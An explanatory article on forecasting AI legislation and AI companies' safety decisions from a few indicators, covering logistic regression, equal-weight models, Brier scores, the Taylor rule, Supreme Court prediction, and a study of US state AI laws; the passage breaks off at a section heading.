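# Forecasting AI regulation and AI companies' safety decisions from a few indicators

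## What it means to forecast a decision from a few indicators

Forecasting from indicators means estimating how likely an event is by applying a fixed rule to a few measurements, called *indicators*, that are known before the event happens. Banks do this when they use a borrower's income and debts to estimate the chance of default. In principle, forecasters could do the same for decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). They might use the unemployment rate, a poll on AI regulation or a model's score on a test of hacking skill to estimate the chance that a legislature passes a law or that a company holds back a product. Researchers have published few direct tests of the method on AI decisions, so much of the groundwork comes from older studies of students, patients, bankruptcies and civil wars.

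The forecasts cover decisions by governments and by companies. Governments pass laws, veto them, issue executive orders and postpone the dates on which rules take effect. Companies pause the training of a model, withhold a finished model from release, add a safeguard, or weaken an earlier pledge, often one in a *frontier safety framework* (a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards). Most government decisions leave a dated public record, and there are many legislatures to compare. Companies decide for themselves what to disclose, and only a handful build the most capable models, so forecasters have few past company decisions to fit their rule to.

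### From indicators to a probability

The forecaster first has to commit to an outcome and a date, for instance "this state will enact a law on AI chatbots by 31 December next year", and to the indicators. The usual rule for a yes-or-no outcome is then logistic regression, which multiplies each indicator by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

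Here p is the forecast probability, the x's are the indicators, the b's are the weights, and b₀ sets the level when every indicator is zero.

Suppose we forecast the chatbot law from two indicators, using invented numbers throughout. Let x₁ be 1 if a single party holds both chambers and the governor's office, and 0 otherwise. Let x₂ be public support for AI regulation, measured in standard deviations above the average state. The weights are b₀ = −2, b₁ = 1.2 and b₂ = 0.5. A state with one-party control and support one standard deviation above average has z = −2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 43%. A state with divided government and support one standard deviation below average has z = −2.5, which gives 8%. At average support, one-party control raises the forecast from 12% to 31%.

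The forecaster estimates the weights from past cases. They might record the value of each indicator at the start of every state legislative session in the last ten years, along with the session's outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. A computer then searches for the weights that make those outcomes most probable.

### Why a few indicators can beat many

Each added indicator, such as lobbying money, news coverage or the number of neighbouring states with a law, requires another weight to be estimated. Each estimate partly reflects chance features of the cases in the sample.

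Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts. The first is randomness in the outcome, which no model removes. The second is bias, the error from using the wrong formula or leaving out something that matters. The third is estimation variance, which measures how far the forecast would have moved if the forecaster had drawn a different sample. Adding indicators tends to lower the bias and raise the variance.

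In ordinary linear regression, the variance, averaged over cases like those in the sample, is σ² × k/n, where σ² is the variance of the random noise, k the number of weights and n the number of past cases. With 20 past cases, two weights add 10% to the unavoidable error and ten weights add 50%. Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but the same tradeoff applies.

A forecaster can predict better by dropping an indicator that matters. In linear regression, leaving out q indicators improves predictions whenever q × σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, is larger than the total squared contribution those indicators make beyond what the remaining ones already capture. Shmueli points out that this tends to happen when the data are noisy, the true weights are small, the indicators overlap heavily, or there are few cases. At least the last two conditions seem to hold for AI decisions.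 Model capabilities, investment and public attention have risen together, which makes their separate effects hard to tell apart, and there are few past cases.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined how well predictions do when nobody fits the weights at all. The forecaster puts each indicator on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, reverses signs where needed so that higher values point towards the outcome, and adds the indicators up with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of the comparisons Dawes reports.

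| Outcome | Cases | Indicators | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights predicted better than equal weights only in the first row, where there were 78 patients per indicator. The grades study had nine students per indicator. In the ratings study, the researchers fitted the weights on half the sample, about 18 students per indicator, and equal weights still predicted better. (The judges' 0.19 in that study is based on only 23 students.) Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per indicator to beat equal weights on new cases. By that rule, a five-indicator model of company pauses would need roughly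 75 to 100 past decisions before fitted weights beat equal ones.

Equal weights do so well because the exact weights matter less than one would think. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Sometimes a single indicator is enough. In one study that Dawes discusses, 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Linear models built for the same task classified about 78% of new cases correctly.

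It is less clear how much of this applies to AI, because equal weighting works only if someone knows which way each indicator points. Dawes is explicit that this knowledge comes from people. The direction is easy to judge for graduate students, since better test scores point to better grades. It isn't obvious whether a high score on a hacking test makes a company more likely to withhold a model or more eager to sell it, and an indicator with the wrong sign makes the forecast worse. A sum of indicators also only ranks cases. To turn it into a probability, the forecaster still has to fit two weights in the logistic formula, b₀ and one for the sum, which is still far fewer than ten.

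### Scoring a forecast

One way to judge a forecasting model is to compare it with the *base rate*, the share of comparable past cases in which the decision went a given way. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-based policy analysis, counts 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015. Congress enacted 14 of them, so the base rate for enactment is 14/558, or 2.5%.

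A person who knows nothing about Congress and answers "no" every time is right about 544 of the 558 bills. That is 97.5% accuracy, even though the person never predicts that a bill will become law. A model should therefore be compared with a *baseline*, a trivial forecast that it must beat to be useful, and judged by a score that a lopsided record can't inflate. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of "yes" cases predicted correctly and the share of "no" cases predicted correctly. Always answering "no" gets 0% of the enacted bills and 100% of the others right, so it scores 0.5, the same as coin-flipping.

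Balanced accuracy scores only yes-or-no forecasts, but a good forecaster usually gives a probability. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed this problem for weather forecasting. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives every bill the base rate of 2.5% is off by 0.975 on each of the 14 enacted bills and by 0.025 on each of the other 544, for a Brier score of about 0.024.

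A model can improve on the base-rate forecast by some scores and still have lower plain accuracy. Suppose a model gives each of 40 promising bills a 25% chance of passing, and ten pass. It gives each of the remaining 518 a 0.8% chance, and four pass. Its Brier score is about 0.021, roughly a sixth better than the base-rate forecast's. If the forecaster treats the 40 promising bills as "yes" answers, balanced accuracy is 0.83. Plain accuracy falls to 93.9%, below that of the constant "no", because 30 of the 40 promising bills fail, so choosing by plain accuracy would mean rejecting the useful model.

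Brier scores can also mislead when events are rare. Forecasting 0% for every bill scores 0.025, barely worse than the baseline of 0.024, even though 14 of the bills became law. A score of 0.021 is a modest improvement here, but it would be excellent on questions where half the answers are yes. A Brier score is therefore informative only when compared with the baseline for the same cases.

### Explaining past decisions and predicting new ones

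Most statistical work on political decisions is meant to explain them. A researcher fits a model to past cases, finds that some indicator has a *statistically significant* weight (one that chance alone would rarely produce), and concludes that the indicator matters. The indicator may well matter, but the model may still forecast new decisions poorly.

A variable can be statistically significant and still predict poorly. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared each variable's significance with its predictive power in two of the most influential statistical models of how civil wars begin. They concluded that significance can badly mislead, and that the field had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance on where the next war would start. Information-systems research has a similar problem. Shmueli cites a search of 1,072 papers in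 two of that field's leading journals, which found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, only seven of which had carried out proper predictive modelling or testing.

Claims that an indicator "predicts" AI regulation can rest on evidence of very different strength. The weakest is a fitted association, which measures how well a model matches the cases used to fit it. A *backtest* checks the model against decisions whose outcomes were already known at the time of the check. This is stronger evidence if it is also an *out-of-sample test*, using decisions that played no part in building the model. The strongest evidence is a forecast recorded before the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but impractical for quick evaluation, since the answers can take months or years to arrive.

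Backtests go wrong mainly through *leakage*, which is information about the outcome reaching the model before it makes its prediction. Some leakage is easy to miss. In an example from Shmueli, a model that explains air fares can use the same month's oil price, but a forecaster doesn't have that price yet and must use an earlier one or forecast it separately. The same problem arises with unemployment in the month of a vote. Revised figures can also leak information. Enron, the American energy company, restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many data repositories no longer carry the original values. A backtest on the restated earnings would use information that nobody had at the time. For economic indicators, it is safest to use each figure as the statistical office first published it.

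### What counts as the outcome

All of this assumes that we know whether the answer was yes or no for every past case. An enactment is known on the day it happens, but a bill that nobody votes on stays pending until the legislature adjourns, which can take two years. The 119th Congress sits until 3 January 2027, so some of the 544 bills above are still pending, and the 2.5% could rise.

Leaving out pending bills can make the enactment rate look much too high. Imagine a legislature with 100 AI bills, eighteen months into a two-year session (the numbers are invented). It has enacted five, the governor has vetoed one, and 94 are pending. The enactment rate among bills with a known result is 83%, but if only one more passes before the session ends, the true rate is 6%. Le and colleagues had this problem when they looked for policy measures recent enough that a language model could not have seen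 the results in training. They could confirm only three failures, one vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures, and they set aside 68 pending predictions to score after Congress adjourns. Paleka and colleagues propose backtesting only on questions where *every* possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the check, which for bills means using completed sessions.

A forecaster also has to decide beforehand what counts as a bill becoming law, because a stand-alone AI bill can fail while its text passes inside a large spending act.

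Company decisions are harder to define and record. "Pause" could mean that a company stopped all training of new models, stopped one training run, kept training but delayed a release, or suspended a single product feature. A model that predicts one of these may be useless for predicting the others. The start date is also uncertain if the company announces the pause weeks later. A company may also pause without telling anyone, and the record would then wrongly show no pause.

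The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a *case*. This is mostly simple for bills, because each bill is one opportunity for a yes. A company has no fixed occasions on which it either pauses or doesn't, so the forecaster has to define them. Suppose five companies paused training four times in total over three years, and no company paused twice in the same year (these numbers are also invented). Counted by company and quarter, that is 4 yeses in 60 cases, a base rate of 7%. Counted by company and year, it is 4 in 15, or 27%. If the companies released 40 models between them and each pause concerned a different model, the rate is 10% per model. All three figures are correct, so a forecast of "10%" can't be scored until the forecaster specifies which kind of case it refers to.

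## Official decisions that a few indicators have predicted

Researchers have used small models to predict official decisions for longer in other fields than in AI. Economists have used them to predict central banks' interest rates, and political scientists have used them to predict US Supreme Court rulings and bargains between European Union governments. Some have closely matched real decisions for years at a time, but they beat simple baselines only narrowly and did badly in other periods.

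### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the US central bank, steers the economy mainly through the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. The economist John Taylor proposed a formula for this rate in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993). It uses two indicators:

r = 2 + p + 0.5(p − 2) + 0.5y

Here r is the interest rate in percent, p is inflation over the previous four quarters, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its trend. The 2 inside the brackets is an inflation target, and the other 2 is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation. With inflation at 3% and output 1% above trend, the formula gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6%. With inflation at 2% and output on trend, it gives 4%.

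Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points. The increase has to exceed one point because borrowers care about the interest rate minus inflation. If the Fed raised its rate by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just as prices were rising faster.

Simulations with large economic models had produced some agreement on which indicators a good rule should use and on the direction of each, but none on the exact weights. Taylor therefore picked round numbers rather than estimating the weights from the Fed's past behaviour. In this respect the formula resembles the equal-weight sums that Dawes studied.

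The formula nevertheless closely matched what the Fed did between 1987 and 1992. Taylor plots the two together and points out one large gap, in late 1987, when the Fed lowered rates after a stock-market crash.

This was a backtest, and forecasting at the time would have been harder. Taylor measured the output gap against a trend for 1984 to 1992, which nobody could have known in 1988. The chart also doesn't compare the formula with a forecast of no change, which is already a good forecast because central banks usually move rates in small steps. Suppose the rate is 5.5%, the formula gives 6%, and the Fed moves to 5.75%. Both forecasts are then off by a quarter point. The formula can therefore stay close to the actual rate for years without helping much to predict the next move. Taylor later described the rule as a recommendation to the Fed, although Wall Street economists were using it to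 forecast rates by 1995.

The formula fits much less well in other periods. From 1965 to 1979, the Fed kept rates below what the formula would have given. Taylor's explanation, as summarised in Hetzel's *The Taylor Rule* (2000), is that the Fed raised its rate by less than one point for each point of inflation before 1979 and by more than one point afterwards. A forecaster who had fitted the weights to the 1970s would therefore have given inflation too little weight in the 1980s.

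The formula also gives too low a rate in deep recessions. With inflation at 1% and output 6% below trend, it gives −0.5%, but the Fed has in practice stopped close to zero. After the pandemic, the formula's rate was too high. In early 2022, US consumer prices were more than 7% higher than a year earlier. At 7% inflation, with output on trend, the formula gives 11.5%, but the Fed was still holding its rate near zero, partly because officials had expected the surge to fade.

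Taylor anticipated this kind of difficulty. In the 1993 paper, he wrote that policymakers need to judge whether a rise in prices is temporary, which means looking at several price measures, financial markets and surveys, and that these are hard to reduce to a formula. He also expected policymakers to depart from any rule after events like the 1987 crash. The two indicators seem to work best when nothing unusual is happening, and a forecaster can't always tell in advance when that will be.

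### The Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court mostly hears appeals, and its nine justices vote either to reverse the lower court's ruling or to affirm it. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, pitted a statistical model against legal experts on the cases argued in the term that began in October 2002. The model used six characteristics of each case, all available before the lawyers argued it in court:

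- the regional appeals court, or "circuit", that the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of party bringing the appeal, such as an employer or the federal government
- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the appealing party argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The team chose these because they were easy to obtain and plausibly related to the outcome. It then built classification trees, which are sequences of simple questions that end in a prediction, from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. One tree predicted whether a decision would be unanimously liberal, and another predicted whether it would be unanimously conservative. If both predictions were positive, or neither was, nine more trees predicted the votes, one for each justice, and the majority became the forecast.

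The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, often the deciding vote, began with whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. If the ruling was liberal, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. If it was conservative, the prediction depended on which circuit the case came from, and then sometimes on whether the federal government was the opposing party and what the case was about.

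The tree was too coarse to distinguish two cases from that term about affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one in the law school and the other in undergraduate admissions. The cases had the same values on all six characteristics, so the tree predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She voted to reverse in the undergraduate case and to affirm in the law school case. Building the tree from more past cases wouldn't have fixed this, because it would still have given both cases the same prediction.

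The human forecasts came from 83 experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They forecast only cases in their own fields and could use any information. The team posted all the forecasts online before oral argument. That would make this the strongest kind of evidence, but because of a programming error, the forecasts first posted for the model were not the ones its trees had produced, and the team had to correct them.

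The model predicted 51 of 68 outcomes correctly (75%), while 59% of the experts' 171 forecasts were correct. The model predicted 67% of individual votes correctly and the experts 68%. The model did better on outcomes largely because it was much better at predicting O'Connor's votes.

Part of the gap comes from how the team counted. Judged by their majority view in each case, the experts were right on 40 cases, wrong on 21 and split on seven. If another expert had broken the ties with the usual success rate, the experts' score would rise to about 65%, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

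Martin and colleagues don't compare either side with someone who answers "reverse" every time. That is a strong baseline, because the Court chooses most of its cases and tends to pick rulings that some justices think are wrong. Joyner's blog post *9TH CIRCUIT* quotes a count in which the Court reversed or vacated the lower court's judgment in 59 of the 80 cases it decided that term, or 74%. Those 80 cases aren't exactly the 68 in the contest, but at that rate, answering "reverse" every time would have been right about 50 times, compared with 51 for the model.

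So the contest is weak evidence that the six characteristics predict the Court's decisions. It is stronger evidence that the experts neglected the base rate, since they did about 15 points worse than they would have by predicting a reversal every time. They may have concentrated on the legal merits of each case and given too little weight to why the Court had agreed to hear it.

The law professor Suzanna Sherry suspected that the model's success with O'Connor was a fluke. In *What's Law Got to Do With It?* (2004), she points out that the trees for O'Connor and Justice Antonin Scalia depend heavily on the circuit a case came from, and that the circuits grouped together have nothing obvious in common. Martin and colleagues warn against interpreting the trees causally and suggest that the pattern reflects how the Court selects its cases. They could be right, and a variable can predict well even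 if nobody understands why. But we would also expect an unexplained pattern if the trees had picked up chance features of the 628 cases.

The results also varied widely by subject. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004), a longer account by the same team, reports that the model did particularly well on economic cases, while the experts did better on cases about the powers of courts. There were only eight cases about the powers of courts, but the difference was large. According to Sherry's breakdown, the model correctly predicted 12.5% of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's votes in them, and the experts 95%. In one of these cases, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm unanimously, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The case depended on the wording of a procedural statute, which experts could read but which wasn't covered by the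 six characteristics the model used.

Information from the courtroom may also help. Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium* reports that Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, predicted the outcomes of 16 cases that term and got 12 right, relying heavily on the justices' questions during oral argument. Her accuracy was also 75%, but she chose which cases to predict, and the model and the experts had to make their predictions before oral argument.

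### Two centuries of rulings, and a rerun

A single term is limited evidence, but *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) tested a different model on about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015. For each term, the researchers trained the model only on earlier terms, so this is an out-of-sample test repeated almost 200 times. The model is large, though. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, which use about 1,500 columns of data derived from the background facts of each case and the justices' voting histories.

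The main baseline predicts whatever outcome was most common over the previous ten terms. It got 67.5% of cases right, and the model got 70.2%. The gain of 2.7 points is roughly 760 extra correct predictions, or about four per term. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the reported results, rises from 0.64 to about 0.67. The researchers picked the ten-term window after seeing which length worked best over the whole period, which gave the baseline some advantage. Over the last hundred years of the test, the model led by nearly five points.

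The ten-term window is needed because the base rate has changed. For most of its history, the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, but over the 35 terms before the study it reversed in 63% of cases. A forecaster who used the average of the whole record would still predict "affirm" today and would have done badly for the last 50 years, while one who always predicted "reverse" would have done badly in the nineteenth century.

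The model performed poorly in its first decades, when it had little past data to learn from, and its lead shrank again under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took over in 2005. Katz and colleagues conclude that the Roberts Court appears less predictable than its immediate predecessors, but they couldn't say whether this reflects a systematic change in how the Court works.

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) rebuilt both models and ran them on the term that began in October 2024. The table combines the three tests.

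| Test | Simple baseline | Six characteristics | Katz and colleagues | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–2015, about 28,000 cases | 67.5% (most common recent outcome) | – | 70.2% | – |
| 2002 term, 68 cases | about 74% (always "reverse") | 75% | – | 59% |
| 2024 term, fewer than 60 cases | 73% (always "reverse") | 72% | 75% | 76% |

The six-characteristic model did slightly worse in 2024 than always predicting "reverse", though Stiglitz had to simplify the 2002 model, so this wasn't an exact replication. The larger model's two-point lead depends on information that arrives late. Katz and colleagues count the time between argument and decision as an indicator, because the Court tends to decide unanimous cases quickly. They argue that this is legitimate because a forecaster can update the number while waiting, but it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast on the day of the argument.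 When Stiglitz removed everything that wasn't available by that day, the larger model's accuracy fell to 73%, the same as the baseline.

On individual votes, the small models do somewhat better than always predicting "reverse". Both rebuilt models got 68% of the votes in the 2024 term right, compared with 65% for that rule. They have no such advantage in predicting the outcome, which is what most people want to know.

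Stiglitz's own model did better than either. It is a language model further trained on 14 terms of lower-court rulings, written briefs and transcripts of oral argument, and it predicted 82% of the outcomes in 2024. Human forecasters on a prediction website predicted 76%, but with fewer than 60 cases, the difference is only three or four cases. The human forecasters could also wait until just before each decision to make their predictions.

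The model also gives probabilities, and its Brier score on individual votes is 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who always predicts "reverse" with certainty, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the term's actual rate, would have scored about 0.23, so the model's score is about a quarter better. The improvement seems to come from reading the documents in each case, which a model with six coarse indicators can't do.

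### Bargaining in the European Union

Governments often negotiate over a quantity, such as a budget, a quota or the date a rule takes effect. A simple model from political science predicts that the outcome will be a weighted average of what the parties want. The model uses three numbers for each party: its position, its power, and how much it cares about the issue (its interest).

predicted outcome = sum of (position × power × interest) / sum of (power × interest)

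Suppose three groups of EU governments are negotiating over how long to postpone a rule on AI. All the numbers here are invented.

| Group | Delay wanted | Power | Interest | Weight (power × interest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 months | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| B | 12 months | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 24 months | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The weights add up to 5.7. The weighted positions add up to 0 + 12 + 48 = 60, so the predicted delay is 60/5.7, or about 10.5 months. Group C has half the total power, but it cares less than group A, and the prediction is slightly closer to no delay than to 24 months.

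The unweighted average of the three positions, a natural baseline, is 12 months. In this example, scoring power and interest changes the forecast by only a month and a half. Testing whether an adjustment of that size makes forecasts better or worse would require many negotiations.

The scores are also imprecise. No official statistics measure a government's interest in an issue, so researchers usually have to ask officials or other experts. If they score group C's interest at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the prediction rises to 12.5 months. An official who already knows that the governments settled on 12 months may remember the supporters of 12 months as more powerful or more committed than they seemed beforehand, so the indicators partly reflect the outcome they are used to predict. Scores collected before the deal can also be wrong, because governments may exaggerate their demands as a bargaining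 tactic.

The formula also leaves out what happens if talks fail. If the governments in this example can't agree, the rule takes effect on its original date, which is what group A wants. If the others need group A's votes, group A can hold out for a short delay, and 10.5 months is probably too high. If they can outvote group A, the delay may well be longer. An average also makes little sense when the parties face a choice with no middle option, such as banning a practice or allowing it.

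To answer a yes-or-no question, the forecaster also needs to know the typical size of the model's errors. Suppose the errors around its prediction of 10.5 months follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. The chance that the delay will be at least 12 months is then about 40%. If the standard deviation is only three months, the chance is 31%. The forecaster therefore needs a record of the model's errors in earlier negotiations.

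Robert Thomson and other political scientists have built such a record for EU laws from around 2000, and they found the weighted average hard to beat with more elaborate bargaining models. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed a rival model that uses much the same three inputs. It simulates rounds of bargaining in which each party decides whether to challenge the others, and parties under pressure shift their positions. Bueno de Mesquita has claimed very high accuracy for it. Critics reply that outsiders can't easily count the misses because he made many of the forecasts for private or government clients. Judging the claimed accuracy would also require comparing it with a baseline, such as always naming the middle option.

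### When small models work

The Fed and the Supreme Court are easier to forecast than most institutions, partly because they have to decide. The Fed reviews its interest rate on a published schedule, and the Court rules on almost every case it hears, so a forecaster only has to predict what they will decide. With an AI bill or a pause in training, the main uncertainty is often whether anyone will act.

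Both institutions also make many similar decisions. The 2002 model had about 105 past cases for each of its six characteristics, well above the 15 or 20 that Dawes recommends. However, some characteristics, such as the circuit, have many possible values and need more data. Taylor had only about two dozen quarters to compare with the formula, but that was enough because earlier research had suggested which indicators to use and the direction of their effects. There is no comparable research on how AI companies respond to, say, a worrying test result.

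Forecasting is easier when the same people keep making the decisions. The nine justices in the 2002 contest had served together since 1994, an unusually long time. When Stiglitz limited the six-characteristic model to the justices sitting in 2024, it had only two earlier terms to learn from and predicted 70% of cases correctly. Using cases back to 2010, regardless of changes in membership, raised this to 72%. Neither version did as well as always predicting "reverse". The forecaster had to choose between using too few cases and including cases decided by a partly different court.

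Some AI decisions share these features. The closest match is an AI dispute that reaches the Supreme Court, because the existing models apply to it directly. However, the 2024 results suggest that a forecaster would do about as well by always predicting that the Court will reverse the lower court. Governors' decisions on AI bills are also a good match, because a governor faces a deadline on each bill, handles many bills a year and usually stays in office for several years. Few of those bills concern AI, so the forecaster would have to assume that governors treat AI bills much like other bills.

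A postponement of duties under the EU's AI Act suits the bargaining model fairly well, because the outcome is a number of months and governments often state their positions. But each postponement is a single negotiation, so estimates of the model's error would have to come from other EU laws.

AI companies' safety decisions are the least like the official decisions that a few indicators have predicted. They are few and unscheduled, and they often depend on indicators that the company itself produces. For example, a company that tests a model's hacking skill knows the score before it decides whether to release the model, but outsiders often see the score only in the documents published on release day, too late to forecast the decision.

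## Which states and countries adopt AI laws

The 50 US states give forecasters more AI decisions to learn from than any other group of governments. Their legislatures work in similar ways and publish every bill and law, but the states differ in wealth, politics and unemployment. Political scientists often study how a policy spreads among states by fitting an *event history model*, a regression that estimates the chance that a state without the policy will adopt it in a given period.

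### One row per state and year

As in the chatbot example earlier, the researcher starts with a table of past indicators and outcomes, here with one row for each state and year. A state leaves the table after its first 1, the year it adopts the law. Here is an invented example:

| State | Year | Unemployment | One-party control | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2019 | 4.1% | yes | 0 |
| A | 2020 | 3.8% | yes | 1 |
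| B | 2019 | 5.0% | no | 0 |
| B | 2020 | 6.2% | no | 0 |
| B | 2021 | 5.5% | no | 0 |

State B may still adopt the law in 2022, but its three zeros will remain correct. Pending bills are therefore less of a problem here than in a count of bills, as long as the table includes only years that have ended.

A logistic regression on these rows gives a probability of adoption for each year. If a state has a 10% chance of adopting in each of the next three years, its chance of adopting within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Forecasting several years ahead also requires guessing future values of the indicators, such as the unemployment rate in 2029.

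### State AI laws from 2018 to 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, fitted such a model to early AI laws. Their list of bills comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted 181 AI bills between 2018 and August 2022. States enacted 27 of them. The model has fifteen indicators:

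- income per person, unemployment, the state's share of US economic activity, and national inflation
- life expectancy and the share of adults with a bachelor's degree
- whether Democrats control the whole state government, the governor's party, the legislature's average ideology, and Donald Trump's share of the last presidential vote
- how professional the legislature is
- whether a bordering state, or an ideologically similar one, has already adopted an AI law
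- the calendar year and the number of earlier AI bills in the state

The team ran two versions of the model. The first-law version drops a state from the data once it adopts an AI law, which leaves 266 rows. The repeat-law version keeps states in the data so they can adopt again, and it has 305 rows. The table gives the weights for seven of the indicators, with standard errors in brackets. The last column converts the first-law weight into a multiplier for the odds of adoption, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from the standard error.

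| Indicator | First-law version | Repeat-law version | Odds multiplier, first-law version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, per point | −1.04 (0.51) | −0.93 (0.42) | 0.35 (0.13 to 0.96) |
| Inflation, per point | −2.51 (0.61) | −1.31 (0.38) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.27) |
| Share of US economy, per point | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.21 (0.09) | 1.35 (0.99 to 1.85) |
| Full Democratic control | 2.19 (1.23) | 1.79 (0.94) | 8.9 (0.8 to 100) |
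| Each later year | 2.94 (0.60) | 1.69 (0.40) | 19 (6 to 61) |
| Each earlier AI bill | 0.69 (0.32) | 0.07 (0.09) | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.7) |
| Bordering state has adopted | 0.86 (0.94) | −0.20 (0.74) | 2.4 (0.4 to 15) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A state with a 20% chance of adopting has odds of 0.25. If its unemployment rate were one percentage point higher, its odds would be multiplied by 0.35, falling to about 0.09, or a chance of 8%. Across the confidence interval, that chance ranges from 3% to 19%. The study therefore supports the claim that unemployment and adoption move in opposite directions, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how strongly they are related.

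Unemployment and inflation both have negative weights, significant at the usual 5% level. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that voters see AI as a threat to jobs, so lawmakers avoid being associated with it when the economy is weak. Economic size and full Democratic control have positive weights, but these are significant only at a looser standard (p below 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce an association this strong less than one time in ten). With fifteen indicators, we would expect one or two associations at that level by chance. The other eight indicators, including income, education and the governor's party, show no significant association.

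Adoption by neighbours isn't a statistically significant predictor either, but the confidence interval runs from less than half the odds of adoption to fifteen times the odds, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none.

The team repeated the analysis with bill introductions as the outcome. Unemployment and inflation still had negative weights, while the weight on Democratic control fell to almost exactly zero. States that had voted more heavily for Trump introduced fewer AI bills.

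Parinandi and colleagues separately analyzed how individual legislators voted when AI bills reached a final vote. On bills meant to protect consumers, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans, and conservative legislators were less likely to vote yes. On other AI bills, such as those promoting the industry, they found no clear division by party or ideology.

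The economic variables had the opposite signs in the simplest model of these votes. Legislators in states with higher unemployment were more likely to vote yes. The team tentatively suggests that legislators like AI bills in hard times but put off passing them. The economy may also affect which bills get a vote at all. Even most Republicans vote yes once a bill gets a vote, so much of the selection must happen earlier, and a good model of votes wouldn't necessarily be a good model of adoption.

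### Too many indicators for 27 laws

Parinandi and colleagues set out to explain adoption, describe their work as a first step, and report no out-of-sample test. The published table also omits the constant b₀, so a forecaster can calculate how the odds change but not a particular state's probability of adoption.

A bigger problem is the small number of events. Statisticians often judge a logistic regression by its *events per predictor*, the number of cases with the rarer outcome divided by the number of indicators. Here the ratio is at most 27/15, or 1.8. The ratio is even lower in the first-law version, because some states, such as Illinois, passed more than one AI law and only the first counts.

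A common guideline is to have at least ten events per predictor. Peter Peduzzi and other medical statisticians popularised it in 1996, after simulations with data on heart patients showed that with fewer events the weights could be biased and their confidence intervals misleading. Eric Vittinghoff and Charles McCulloch ran a wider set of simulations in 2007 and argued that five to nine events are often enough. Maarten van Smeden and colleagues argued in 2016 that no fixed number is well justified. The number of cases a model needs also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the indicators predict it.

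The AI-law model has only 1.8 events per predictor, which is below even the range of two to four where Vittinghoff and McCulloch still found frequent problems. Its 27 laws would support two indicators under the ten-event guideline, or five indicators at five events per predictor.

The study had so few events that the team had to drop an indicator they wanted to include, which was whether one party held both chambers of the legislature. It "predicted adoption perfectly" in the sample, presumably because no state with a divided legislature had adopted an AI law. Few states have divided legislatures, so this could easily be a coincidence, but a logistic regression would give the indicator an infinite weight.

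We can roughly estimate how much of the model's fit would carry over to new data. The usual measure of fit is the log likelihood, which is the sum, over all rows, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Values closer to zero are better. The repeat-law version scores −67.1. If all 27 laws count as events, a model that gives every row the same 8.9% chance scores −91.2, so the fifteen indicators gain about 24 points. Hirotugu Akaike's standard correction for overfitting subtracts one point per added weight, which leaves a gain of about 9. That is probably still too high, because the correction works best in large samples. It also estimates the gain on new rows from the same years, not from later ones. Some of the gain must also come from the calendar year alone, but the study doesn't report how well a model using only the year would fit.

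### Six values of inflation

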